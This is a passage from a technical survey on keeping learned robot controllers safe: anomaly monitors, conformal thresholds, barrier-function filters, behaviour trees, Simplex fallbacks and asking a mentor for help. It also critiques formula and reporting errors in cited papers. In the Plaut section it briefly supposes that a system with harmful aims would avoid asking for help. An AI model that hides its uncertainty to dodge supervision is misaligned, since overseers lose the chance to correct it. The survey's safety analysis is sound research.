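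A third option is to widen the bounds after a surprise. The safety filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) does this by comparing its model's predictions with what happens, and it was safer than existing methods in simulation and on hardware. The paper acknowledges that the filter is reactive and has no formal guarantee. In the example of the falling load, the first prediction error would occur at the collision, too late for the filter to prevent it.

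## Detecting an unfamiliar situation and recovering from it

An adaptive policy can handle only a limited range of changes, but it still produces actions outside that range, because a neural network returns an output for any input, however little that input resembles its training data. Designers can therefore add a monitor, a program that runs alongside the policy, computes a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. After an alarm, the machine has to change what it is doing.

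### Four signals and what they miss

The first signal is distance from the training data. The policy's vision network turns each camera image into a list of numbers called features, and the monitor measures how far these are from the features of the demonstration images. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature normally varies. A difference of 6 counts as 3 units for a feature with a standard deviation of 2, but as 1 unit if the standard deviation is 6.

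Disagreement among models is another sign of an unfamiliar situation. The designer trains several copies of the policy from different random starting points and measures how much their actions differ. The copies should agree where the training data determine the right action, but may differ elsewhere.

If a policy predicts several future actions at once, a monitor can also check whether its successive predictions agree. For example, the policy might predict that the gripper will be moving left half a second from now, then in its next prediction have the gripper moving right at that same moment. Repeated reversals suggest that the policy has no stable plan.

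Finally, the designer can train a separate network on successful and failed runs to predict failure directly.

| Signal | Responds to | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Unfamiliar views and objects | A worn motor, if the image looks normal; failures in familiar states |
| Disagreement among models | States where the data leave the action open | Mistakes that all the copies share |
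| Inconsistent actions | A policy that keeps changing its plan | A policy that steadily pursues the wrong object |
| Predicted failure | Failures like those in its training data | New kinds of failure |

Copies of a policy can often make the same mistakes. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, trained five copies of a robot policy and used the variance of their actions to predict failure. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen unsafe state a worse score than a randomly chosen safe one. The AUROC was 0.525, barely better than guessing, because the copies tended to agree on the wrong action.

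A worn motor is easier to detect by comparing the machine's predicted motion with its actual motion. None of these signals reliably detects a change in priorities. A failing battery or a fire alarm does not change the camera image or the policy's actions, so the machine needs a battery gauge or a link to the alarm, and a rule for how to respond.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a robot has completed 99 successful runs, and the designer has recorded the highest score in each. The monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds the 95th smallest of these 99. If the robot makes another successful run of the same kind, that run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places set off the alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This method is a simple case of conformal prediction and works for any distribution of scores.

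The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the designer might have collected. For any particular set, the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 9%. Using one score per run also matters, because a threshold that 5% of individual steps exceed would set off an alarm in about 98% of 80-step runs if the steps were independent.

The calculation uses no failed runs, so it places no limit on how many failures the monitor misses. If failed runs have the same distribution of scores as successful ones, the monitor catches only 5% of the failures. A robot that confidently picks up the wrong object may well have a low score.

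The limit on false alarms is also no longer guaranteed if conditions change. Suppose the scores of successful runs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the threshold is about 95. If brighter lighting adds 20 to every score, a quarter of successful runs will set off the alarm. The guarantee therefore fails in the situations the monitor is supposed to detect, although a sudden rise in alarms is a useful sign that something has changed.

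### Keeping the goal visible and recognisable

Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether the goal is in the camera's view and whether the policy's own vision network can recognise it. These two conditions define the region for their "execution guarantee", under which a policy achieves its highest attainable success rate.

To map this region, a program shifts and tilts the gripper positions recorded in the demonstrations. It discards positions that are too close to the table, too far from the object or at too steep an angle. For the rest, it renders the camera's view using Gaussian splatting, which builds a three-dimensional scene from photographs. It then scores each view for visibility and recognisability. Visibility is 1 when the object is in the middle of the image and falls as the object nears the edges. Recognisability is exp(−D²/2), where D is the Mahalanobis distance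 between the rendered view and the demonstrations. The safety function h is the product of the two scores. At run time, a recovery controller changes the policy's action as little as possible while keeping the robot in the region.

The researchers tested two policies, Diffusion Policy and Crossway Diffusion Policy, on lifting an object in simulation and on sorting candy with a real robot arm. The cluttered versions of both tasks added distracting objects. The table gives the success rates from the largest batches, which had 120 runs in simulation and 50 on the real robot.

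| Setting | Policy | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, clean | Crossway | 92% | 100% |
| Simulation, clean | Diffusion | 68% | 99% |
| Simulation, cluttered | Crossway | 50% | 79% |
| Simulation, cluttered | Diffusion | 80% | 92% |
| Real, clean | Crossway | 60% | 87% |
| Real, clean | Diffusion | 70% | 85% |
| Real, cluttered | Crossway | 59% | 84% |
| Real, cluttered | Diffusion | 68% | 86% |

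Recovery made a larger difference when the tests combined new starting positions, disturbances during the run and unfamiliar objects. With these changes in the clean real-world setting, the two policies succeeded in 42% and 45% of runs without recovery, and in 84% and 83% with it. Some of the reported rates need explaining, since 87% of 50 runs would be 43.5 runs, but recovery improved the success rate in every setting.

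### Why this is not yet a guarantee

The argument assumes that nothing hides the goal unless it also did so in the demonstrations, which excludes a common change in surroundings, such as somebody's hand in front of the object. It also assumes that the robot can move in any direction at will and follow any unobstructed straight path to the goal, which rules out drones and the cart-pole system.

Even with these assumptions, a robot that stays in the region is not guaranteed to reach the goal, although Ahmed and colleagues state formally that it eventually will. A policy can see and recognise an object and still grasp it badly, and the researchers acknowledge that h does not measure whether a grasp is feasible. On the real robot, 13–16% of runs failed with the recovery controller active. In those runs, either the robot left the region or staying in it was not enough.

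The definition in words is weaker than the formal statement, because a policy's highest attainable success rate might be only 40%. That rate is also hard to determine, and the researchers use the best result observed in tests without recovery. In clean simulation, Diffusion Policy scored 40% over 60 runs and 70% over 100 runs without recovery, and 98% or more with it. If adding the controller can raise the "highest attainable" rate this much, the earlier figures were not maximums. The tests provide a useful measurement, but they support only the claim that these policies did better with the controller than without it.

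The formulas also contain errors. The method requires h to be negative outside the region, but h is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, so it is never negative. As written, the region contains every state the program considers. Subtracting a threshold from the product would fix this. Recognisability would also be almost zero for nearly every familiar view unless the program rescales the distance. With 512 features, D² averages 512 over the demonstration images, and a D² of 512 gives a score of exp(−256), or about 10⁻¹¹¹.

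The most serious error is in the rule for the recovery controller. If the action u is the robot's velocity, then ∇h·u is the rate at which h changes, and the standard barrier condition ḣ ≥ −αh becomes

∇h·u ≥ −αh

Ahmed and colleagues print

∇h·u ≤ αh

In the wall example from the first section, with α = 2, the standard condition stops a robot 0.1 metres from the wall from approaching faster than 0.2 metres per second. The printed rule would instead stop it from moving away faster than that. It would let the robot approach the wall at 5 metres per second, and a robot already at the wall could not back away. The rule also contradicts the researchers' requirement that h must increase at the edge of the region. A controller that followed it would probably not have improved success so much, so the error may be only in the paper. Anyone who reproduces the method should use the standard condition.

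### TAIL-Safe: a learned score with a way back

In TAIL-Safe, Ahmed and Begum keep visibility and recognisability and add graspability, which measures how closely the gripper's pose matches a good grasp. A small network called WeightNet weights the three scores and subtracts a threshold, so the result h can now be negative. The weights depend on the stage of the task. Visibility counts most during the approach, but graspability matters more during the grasp because the gripper hides the object. With equal weights, the monitor classified none of 152 successful runs as safe.

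A good score now doesn't rule out failure later, so the system also learns a function Q(s, a) that predicts the worst score to come if the policy continues from state s after action a. The training labels work backwards from the end of each run:

y(t) = min(h(t), 0.99·y(t+1)), with a final label of 1 for success and −1 for failure

For example, suppose the scores in a run are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The labels are about 0.29, 0.30 and 0.30 if the run then succeeds, but about −0.97, −0.98 and −0.99 if it fails, even though every score was positive. Q can therefore learn to predict a failure before the scores turn negative.

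This training needs examples of failure, which are dangerous to collect on a real robot. The researchers instead built a visual copy of the workspace in about 20 minutes using Gaussian splatting. They ran the policy there about 500 times per task, with objects moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees. About 40% of these runs failed.

During operation, the policy acts freely while Q is at least zero. If Q is negative, the program moves the action 0.05 in the direction that raises Q fastest and checks again. It halts if Q is still negative after ten tries.

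This works only if Q has a useful slope, which accurate detection does not ensure. Ahmed and Begum trained an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier for comparison. Its AUROC was 0.987, close to TAIL-Safe's 0.999, but its output was almost flat in 97.4% of the unsafe cases, and recovery worked only 6.9% of the time. They therefore shape Q like a hill, with its peak at actions from successful runs. In a separate test from 200 unsafe states, adding the hill raised the recovery rate from 35% to 100%.

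The researchers also limit the slope of Q to 2.5 so that corrections don't change abruptly. Each move of 0.05 can then raise Q by at most 0.125, and the reported average of 2.3 moves can raise it by at most about 0.29. Most recoveries must therefore have started just outside the safe set, so the method depends on early alarms.

| Task | Runs per condition | Success without TAIL-Safe | Success with TAIL-Safe | Recoveries per run |
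|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated candy picking | 200 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Simulated pick-and-place | 200 | 23.3% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Real candy picking | 50 | 25.0% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Real pick-and-place | 50 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.85 |

Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, which would still be a great improvement. But the reported numbers are not quite consistent. In simulated candy picking, 80% of runs failed without the monitor and none failed with it, so there should have been at least 0.8 recoveries per run on average, not 0.63. Perhaps the runs without the monitor started from harder positions, in which case the table overstates the benefit. The 25.0% figure also cannot come from 50 runs, because it would correspond to 12.5 runs.

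The warning time is uncertain too, because Ahmed and Begum give it as 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 milliseconds in another. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels about 10 centimetres in the longer time and 6 millimetres in the shorter, so whether there is room to correct anything depends on which figure is right. WeightNet's reported accuracy of 99.3% also appears to have been measured on the 270 runs used to train it.

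Ahmed and Begum claim only an empirical safe set, not a proven one. They report that Q becomes unreliable when objects are more than 5 centimetres or 30 degrees from their usual poses. TAIL-Safe makes a policy much more dependable within a known range of variation, but it therefore gives little protection against events outside that range.

### What to do after an alarm

Correcting the action suits small errors in conditions covered by the monitor's training data. After an unfamiliar event, the learned function that produces the correction may be as wrong as the policy. A designer could have the machine apply the correction only when the situation is close enough to the training data, and stop otherwise.

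Stopping is a good default for a robot arm above a table, but it is dangerous for a drone to cut its motors or for a car to stop in the fast lane of a motorway, and a cart balancing a pole would drop it. Stopping also takes room. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle travels an extra 10 metres before braking if the alarm comes half a second late.

False alarms are a problem even where stopping is safe. Suppose 2% of runs would fail, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also stops 5% of the runs that would succeed. In 1,000 runs, it makes 18 useful stops and 49 needless ones. An operator who finds that nearly three in four alarms are false may start to ignore them. Raising the threshold reduces needless stops, but the monitor then misses more failures and detects others later, because the score takes longer to reach the threshold.

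If the machine can neither correct itself nor stop, it needs a fallback controller, such as one that makes it pull over or land. The monitor's score doesn't indicate which fallback to choose. A language model, or a model that also processes images, may help because the choice often depends on interpreting the surroundings. For example, a flat roof is a reasonable place to land unless it is on fire or full of people. The designer can give the model a description or image of the scene and a short list of prepared fallbacks. The list keeps the model from inventing manoeuvres, but the model can still choose a bad fallback.

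Such a model may also be slow. If it takes two seconds to answer, a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres and may pass the last point from which it could reach one of the landing sites. The drone should slow down or follow a path that keeps every fallback possible, and it needs a default action in case no answer arrives in time.

### The case for asking for help

Plaut argues that unfamiliar situations are inevitable because no training set can cover everything and the world keeps changing. Some are also ambiguous, such as when a coffee robot finds a vase on its worktop. Constant human supervision would help, but there are too few people to provide it and they often react too slowly. An AI supervisor might misjudge the same situations. Plaut therefore wants the machine to decide when to ask for help and to act cautiously until help arrives.

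One objection is that a few supervisors could not answer requests from many machines. Plaut replies that any machine in a high-stakes role should have at least partial supervision, but acknowledges that commercial pressure may lead companies to deploy machines without it. Another objection is that a system with harmful aims would avoid asking for help. Plaut agrees, and proposes the method as part of training a system to behave well, to be used alongside other ways of catching one that doesn't.

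Knowing when to ask for help is harder. Plaut and collaborators tested this in CoinRun, the game in which a policy learns to run right instead of collecting the coin. The policy could hand control to a mentor (a supervisor who knows the right goal) for the rest of the level. One detector triggered a request for help when models disagreed, and another did so when an observation fell outside a boundary around the training data. Neither did better than deciding at random, at the start of a level, whether to ask. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is too subtle a change for such detectors.

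Two simpler rules did best: asking for help when the policy's most probable action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation. A character that has run past its coin tends to stay in the level longer, so it has more chances to ask under the second rule. That rule works only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, waiting for a random request could be fatal.

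### What the theorems require

Theory gives a clearer account of when asking for help can work. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers a machine that acts for T steps and can ask a mentor for the right action at any of them. The paper first proves that, in the worst case, if the share of steps on which the machine asks shrinks toward zero as T grows, the machine is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

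The construction divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the machine asks for help 1,000 times. At least 90% of the sections remain unknown, so it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. If the average risk of catastrophe per wrong guess is 1 in 40,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

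Two further assumptions make success possible. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. Second, advice must carry over between similar situations. If a is the mentor's action in situation x, a′ is the mentor's action in x′, and μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, then

|μ(x, a) − μ(x, a′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

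Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. It allows a simple rule in which the machine follows its learned policy if the mentor has recommended the same action in a nearby situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. Suppose "nearby" means within 0.02, and the mentor has said "brake" at 0.40 and "accelerate" at 0.70. At 0.41, the machine may brake without asking, but it must ask before accelerating. With suitable settings, the share of steps on which the machine asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero as T grows.

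*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to machines that must also perform well where some mistakes are permanent. The algorithm's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and, as before, the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The result only compares the algorithm with the mentor, so it offers little safety if the mentor is careless.

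The agent may be slow to become independent. In the paper's main bound for avoiding catastrophe, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, for a million steps this gives 3% with one dimension, 42% with seven and 95% with 128, the number of visual features in TAIL-Safe. The algorithm also needs exact distances between situations, which Plaut calls unrealistic. The CoinRun results show that practical detectors can fall far short of that ideal.

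For cases where no mentor is available, Plaut describes a further theorem, proved with Sarah Liaw, about a machine that chooses at each step between its learned policy and a safe fallback that gives zero reward. The machine tries its policy only in situations close enough to its training data that a mistake cannot do much harm, and cautiously widens this range. Its average performance approaches the best possible if situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution and the reward never changes abruptly between similar situations. The proof also requires the fallback to be harmless in every situation, so it does not apply to a drone whose only fallback is to cut its motors.

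## Combining a learned policy with controllers that carry guarantees

An alarm is useful only if a dependable controller can take over from the state in which the learned policy has left the machine. Engineers often have such a controller already. It may be slow, like the model-based controller that takes twice as long as a neural network to swing up the pole, but its guarantees have been proved. The learned policy can then control the machine most of the time, with the older controller as a backup. Switching between them needs its own proof, because two controllers that each work well alone can undo each other's progress.

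### Behaviour trees

Many times a second, a behaviour tree chooses which controller to run. The idea came from video games, where designers wanted to build complicated characters out of simple behaviours, and later spread to robotics.

The bottom of the tree holds conditions and actions. A condition checks a fact, such as whether a door is open, and an action runs a controller, such as one that opens the door. The program sends a signal called a tick down from the top of the tree at a fixed rate. Every part that receives the tick returns Success, Failure or Running, except that conditions never return Running.

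Nodes higher up direct the ticks. A Sequence ticks its children from left to right for as long as they return Success, and a Fallback does so for as long as they return Failure. Either node stops at the first child that returns anything else and passes that result upwards. A robot that has to get through a door might use this tree:

Sequence(Fallback(door open?, open the door), drive through)

If the door is open, the condition returns Success, so the Fallback does too and the robot drives. If somebody then shuts the door, the condition returns Failure on the next tick and the robot goes back to opening it. If a passer-by holds the door open, the robot skips opening it.

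The designer doesn't have to program these switches one by one. The usual alternative is a state machine, where Sprague and Ögren count N(N − 1) possible switches between N controllers, or 90 for ten controllers.

### An emergency controller, a timer and a learned policy

In their 2018 paper, Sprague and Ögren put a learned policy into a tree with two older controllers:

Sequence(Fallback(safety OK?, emergency controller), Fallback(time left?, model-based controller), learned policy)

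While the machine is far from the unsafe set and time remains, both Fallbacks immediately return Success and the learned policy acts. Near the unsafe set, the emergency controller runs and returns Running, so the tick goes no further. After the time limit, the model-based controller takes over permanently, except when the emergency controller interrupts it.

The theorem says that this tree is safe and reaches the goal set by a fixed deadline if:

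- the emergency controller is safe from every state within a distance d of the region where it hands back control, and always returns the state to that region by some deadline
- neither of the other controllers can move the state by as much as d in one time step
- the model-based controller reaches the goal set by some deadline from every state in its region of attraction, without leaving that region on the way
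- the region where the emergency controller hands back control is exactly the region of attraction together with the goal set

The only condition on the learned policy is the limit on its step length. The policy can be a badly trained network, or one whose training did not include the present situation.

### How the proof works

Suppose a robot moves along a line that ends in a cliff at x = 0. The emergency controller takes over whenever the robot is less than 1 metre from the edge. An engineer has proved that this controller keeps the robot safe if it takes over at a distance of 0.5 metres or more. The ground is too loose for a proof any closer than that. The tree ticks every 0.1 seconds.

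The whole argument for safety is that the learned policy cannot move the robot past the protected strip between ticks. At a top speed of 2 metres per second, the policy can move the robot at most 0.2 metres per tick. At worst, it takes the robot from 1 metre to 0.8, where the emergency controller's proof still holds. At 6 metres per second, it could take the robot from 1 metre to 0.4 in one tick and skip the strip entirely. The designer would then need more frequent ticks, a lower speed limit or a wider strip.

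Convergence depends only on what happens after the learned policy's time limit. If the robot is too close to the edge at that point, the emergency controller brings it back to the region of attraction. The model-based controller then keeps the robot inside that region until it reaches the goal, so the emergency controller is not triggered again. The overall deadline is the learned policy's time limit plus the deadlines of the other two controllers. If these are 10, 5 and 20 seconds, for example, the robot reaches the goal within 35 seconds.

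The exact match between regions is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the goal is at the top of a ramp, and the model-based controller has to back up to 0.9 metres from the cliff for a run-up. The emergency controller interrupts at 1 metre and drives the robot forward. The model-based controller then backs up again, and the cycle repeats forever, even though each controller works as designed. If the region of attraction instead began 2 metres from the cliff, the emergency controller would hand over the robot where the model-based controller has no guarantee.

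Sprague and Ögren loosen the condition with hysteresis, meaning different limits for taking control and giving it back. For example, the emergency controller might take over when the robot is less than 0.8 metres from the edge and keep control until it is 2 metres away. The region of attraction, which begins at 0.9 metres, now only has to begin between these limits. After a rescue, the model-based controller starts well inside its region and can make its run-up without interruption. The safety margin is still sufficient, because one step from 0.8 metres takes the robot no closer to the edge than 0.6 metres.

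A gap remains between 0.8 and 0.9 metres, where the emergency controller does not act and the model-based controller has no guarantee. The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that the robot cannot stay in this strip for ever. If it leaves towards the cliff, the emergency controller takes it to 2 metres and the previous argument applies.

### What the guarantee cost on the pendulum

For the cart and pole, the emergency controller ignores the pole. It pushes the cart back at full strength, brings it to rest near the middle of the track and hands over. The model-based controller can then swing the pole up from whatever position it is in. Sprague and Ögren compared the combined tree with its parts in simulation:

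| Controller | Time to swing up (s) | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimum | 10.249 | 3.696 |
| Learned controller | 10.253 | 3.734 |
| Behaviour tree | 14.785 | 4.479 |
| Model-based controller | 20.161 | 8.402 |

The tree took 44% longer and needed 20% more push than the learned controller, but it needed only about half as much push as the model-based controller. Some of the delay may come from the time limit. In one of the plotted runs, the timer switches to the model-based controller after 10 seconds, a quarter of a second before the learned controller would have finished. If the run in the table used the same limit, a slightly longer one could have removed most of the delay.

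The guarantee also requires a lot of room. The model-based controller may stray about 41 units to either side of the middle. With a maximum push of 1, a cart that accelerates across this whole 82-unit range can reach a speed of 12.8 and then needs another 82 units to stop. The proof therefore holds only if there is no obstacle within about 123 units of the middle.

In another plotted run, the emergency controller takes over at 4 units instead of 41. That is a more realistic track, but the proof would cover it only if someone showed that the model-based controller stays within 4 units. As printed, the proof also swaps the two hysteresis regions, which the paper's algorithms give in the right order.

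### Cycles that come to an end

Some tasks need cycles; for example, a surveying robot may have to leave its path, recharge and come back several times. In 2023, Sprague and Ögren proved a more general theorem that allows such cycles.

The proof divides the state space according to which controller acts, then divides each part into the goal region, the rest of the region of attraction, and everything else. It draws an arrow wherever the state could pass from one piece to another. Nobody knows how the state will move outside a region of attraction, so pieces there have arrows to every neighbouring piece. Whenever arrows form a loop, the proof merges the pieces in it into one group. If there are n groups outside the goal and the state leaves each within a time T, it must reach the goal within nT.

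For the surveying robot, "go home", "charge", "go to the path" and "follow the path" merge into one group. The designer still has to show that the robot eventually leaves this group. Suppose the robot turns back at half charge, and reaching the next unsurveyed stretch uses half a charge. It will then turn back as soon as it arrives, and the cycle will never end. An ageing battery could cause this problem in a robot whose cycle used to end.

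The same theorem covers a learned policy with no region of attraction at all, in a tree like this:

Fallback(task done?, Sequence(time left?, risk OK?, learned policy), Sequence(time left?, reduce risk), model-based controller)

The learned policy and the risk-reducing controller may pass control of the machine back and forth until the timer runs out. The model-based controller then takes over and must be able to finish the task from whatever state the machine is in. The "risk OK" condition has to ensure this, which is difficult. For example, if the learned policy pushes a cup off the table and breaks it within the time limit, the model-based controller cannot repair it.

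To prevent rapid switching, known as chattering, Sprague and Ögren suggest waiting until the risk has been acceptable for some time, say two seconds, before letting the learned policy act. A counter rises by a fixed amount at each step, and the learned policy may act when the counter reaches 1. As printed, however, the discrete-step rule resets the counter to 0 on the step after it reaches 1. With ten steps per second and a two-second wait, the learned policy would act on only one step in every 21. The counter should stay at 1 until the risk condition fails.

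### Correcting an action instead of replacing the controller

A safety filter leaves the learned policy in charge and changes only the actions that would endanger safety. With a barrier function h, it solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise (u − u_p)² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh

Here u_p is the action the policy proposes and u is the action the machine carries out. If u_p satisfies the barrier condition, the filter returns it unchanged.

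In the earlier wall example, the action sets the velocity and h is the distance to the wall. A cart is 0.5 metres away, α is 1 per second, and the policy outputs −2 metres per second. The condition requires u ≥ −0.5, so the filter returns −0.5, the closest permitted value. With α = 4, the filter would have left −2 unchanged. In two dimensions, the filter reduces only the speed toward the wall. For a robot at the same distance with α = 1, it changes (−2, 1) to (−0.5, 1), where the second number is the velocity parallel to the wall.

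For most machines the action enters the equations linearly, so ḣ = p + q·u, where p and q depend on the state. If the proposal breaks a single such condition, the solution is

u = u_p + q(−αh − p − q·u_p)/|q|²

In the first example, p = 0 and q = 1, which gives −2 + (−0.5 + 2) = −0.5. The formula fails if q is zero, which happens when the action sets the acceleration and h is only the distance to the wall. The barrier function then has to include the speed, as it did for the cart that needed room to brake.

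If an unmodelled push of up to 0.3 metres per second is possible, the filter has to assume a full-strength push towards the wall. At 0.5 metres from the wall, the condition becomes u − 0.3 ≥ −0.5, so the cart may approach at no more than 0.2 metres per second. At 0.3 metres it may not approach at all, and closer than that it has to back away. If the push never comes, the filter therefore keeps the cart from reaching a charging point 0.1 metres from the wall.

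Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, note that robust filters may restrict a machine too much, and propose learning the model's error instead. They compare the measured ḣ with the model's prediction and train a network to predict the difference. The filter uses the corrected prediction in the next round of data collection, and they continue training on all the data so far, as in DAgger. Because each new controller visits new states, they mix it with the original one and increase its share gradually.

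In the wall example, such data might show that the push is 0.1 metres per second, give or take 0.05. The filter could then allow an approach at 0.35 metres per second. But the 0.05 margin is now an estimate too, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining error weakens safety. They also assume that a barrier function that works for the model works for the real machine. That is plausible for the Segway they developed the method for, whose mass and electrical properties differed from the model by up to 15%, but not for a machine with a dead motor.

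### Simplex, and a supervisor that simulates first

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified, high-performance system with a simpler, verified one. A monitor gives control to the verified system when the machine nears the boundary of a precomputed region. *DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) proposes a version for drones and cars but reports no test results. Each system has its own perception, planning and control, and the verified system uses only the reliable sensors, because a backup that depends on the same camera as the learned policy will fail with it in fog. The learned system keeps collecting data and learning while the verified system is in control, so it may recover.

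The abilities of the verified backup controller determine how much freedom the learned policy has. A backup that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 36 metres to stop from 12 metres per second. A learned policy that can brake three times as hard needs only 12 metres, but it still has to give up control when 36 metres remain so that the backup has room to stop.

Hsu and colleagues describe a supervisor that needs no verified controller. It relies on a simulator to check their learned reach-avoid policy, which is not assumed to be safe. Before the machine carries out an action from any other policy, the supervisor simulates that action followed by the reach-avoid policy. If the simulated run reaches the goal safely, the machine may take the action. If not, the reach-avoid policy takes over immediately. An earlier simulation has already shown this policy succeeding from the current state,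 so a safe way forward always exists.

Suppose a vehicle travels at 4 metres per second towards a wall 5 metres away and should stop within a metre of it. The reach-avoid policy brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 4 metres to stop. Another policy proposes to coast for 0.1 seconds at a time. The first step would leave 4.6 metres and the second 4.2, so the supervisor allows both. A third would leave only 3.8 metres, and the simulation ends in a crash. The supervisor rejects that step, and the vehicle brakes and stops 20 centimetres from the wall.

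On the two simulated cars, this check reduces the value network's false-success rate to zero by construction, as long as the simulator is accurate. The check still ruled out some good states, with false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%, because the learned policy fails from some states where a better one would succeed. An inaccurate simulator is a more serious problem. If the brakes in the wall example are 10% weaker than simulated, the vehicle hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second.

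### Safe but stuck

A filter can stop a robot from reaching its goal. For example, the goal might be at (0, 0), behind a wall that runs along x = 1 from y = −2 to y = 2. The robot starts at (3, 1), and the policy drives it straight towards the goal at a speed equal to its distance from the goal. The filter slows the motion towards the wall and leaves the motion along the wall unchanged, so the robot ends up at (1, 0), against the wall and directly opposite the goal. The same happens from any other starting point in front of the wall.

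Whether the robot gets stuck depends greatly on the obstacle's shape. With a round obstacle of radius 0.5 centred at (1, 0), only a robot exactly behind it gets stuck. A robot touching the obstacle one degree away from that position slides a quarter of the way round in about 2.4 seconds. A few tests with round obstacles could therefore give a designer false confidence.

The filter works as intended in both cases, since it enforces only safety. Escaping the wall requires a controller that can plan a route around it and a rule for when to switch to that controller. A timer like Sprague and Ögren's is enough of a rule if the model-based controller does the planning. Hsu and colleagues' supervisor would reject any state from which the simulated run gets stuck, but it preserves only the ability to reach the goal. A policy that drives in circles well away from danger would pass every check and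 never arrive, so the supervisor needs a time limit too.

### How unforeseen events break the guarantees

In all these arrangements, the guarantees depend on parts of the system other than the learned policy, and an unforeseen event can break those parts too.

| Event | What goes wrong | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A push | The state moves further in one step than the proof allows | Add the largest expected push to the step length |
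| A worn motor | The emergency controller needs more room than before | Measure its performance regularly and make it take over earlier |
| A new obstacle | The safety condition still describes the old unsafe set | Update the unsafe set from sensors that the trusted controller can rely on |
| A new priority | Every controller converges to the old goal | Add a branch with higher priority and its own controller |

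In the cliff example, a shove of 0.4 metres on top of a normal step of 0.2 could take the robot from 1 metre to 0.4 metres from the edge, outside the region where the emergency controller is proven to work. Having the emergency controller take over at 1.1 metres would keep the robot within that region, but the learned policy would lose another 10 centimetres of room to operate, and a stronger shove would still push the robot out.

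New priorities are the easiest of these events to handle in a behaviour tree, if the designer anticipated them. For example, a "no fire alarm" condition at the front of the tree can interrupt everything else when an alarm sounds. The new branch needs the same analysis as the old ones, because an evacuation controller and an emergency controller can also work against each other.

### Training with the filter on

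A designer can add the filter after training the policy or keep it on during training. Adding it afterwards is simpler and works with a policy that somebody else has trained. But each correction moves the machine away from where the policy's own action would have taken it, and frequent corrections lead to states that did not occur in training. The policy may respond badly in those states, even though the filter keeps the machine safe.

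Filtering during training avoids this mismatch and protects a real machine while it explores, but the policy can come to depend on the filter. At 0.5 metres from the wall, with α = 1, the filter changes every proposal below −0.5 to −0.5. These proposals all earn the same reward, so training does not favour −0.5 over −2. If the filter later fails, a policy that proposes −2 hits the wall in a quarter of a second. A penalty on the squared correction, (u − u_p)², solves much of this problem. The penalty is 2.25 for proposing −2 and zero for proposing −0.5.

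Cao and Borrelli's 2026 race-car experiments give some idea of how much a policy can learn from filtered training. Copying a filtered expert and alternating imitation with steps towards safe actions each made the networks break the track limits less often when driving without the filter, but neither method made the filter unnecessary. The experiments concern imitation and do not measure how the networks would drive with a filter.

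On this evidence, the reasonable choice for a dangerous machine is to filter the policy's actions during training, penalise corrections and keep the filter on in operation. The designer should also test the policy in simulation from time to time with the filter off. If the policy often crashes in these tests, it depends on the filter to avoid crashing, and any error in the filter's model will matter a great deal.

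## Testing convergence, safety and adaptation

Switching off the safety filter shows how much a policy depends on it, but only if the test records more than whether the policy reaches its goal. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 test runs. It reaches the goal in 92, but enters the unsafe set on the way in 9 of those runs. Of the other 8 runs, 3 enter the unsafe set and 5 run out of time without entering it.

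| | Stayed safe | Entered the unsafe set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 83 | 9 | 92 |
| Missed the goal | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The success rate is 92%, the rate of success without harm is 83% and the harm rate is 12%. Readers can calculate all three from the four counts of successes and failures with and without harm, but they can't calculate the other two from the success rate alone.

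### What else to record

Measuring time to the goal requires a rule for runs that never reach it. If a new version of the robot fails to complete its slowest deliveries, the average time over successful runs falls even though the robot has become worse. The median over all runs avoids this if unfinished runs count as longer than any finished run.

If a task requires the machine to stay in the goal set, the test has to continue after arrival for the period stated in the specification. To measure recovery, the tester can pair disturbed runs with undisturbed ones, as Goyal did, and record the share of disturbed runs that still arrive safely and how much longer they take. If the undisturbed run also fails, the disturbance may not be the cause.

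Tests should also record interventions and count separately the takeovers by a person, takeovers by a fallback controller and corrections by a safety filter. A run that avoids a collision only because an operator took over at the last moment is not evidence that the policy is safe.

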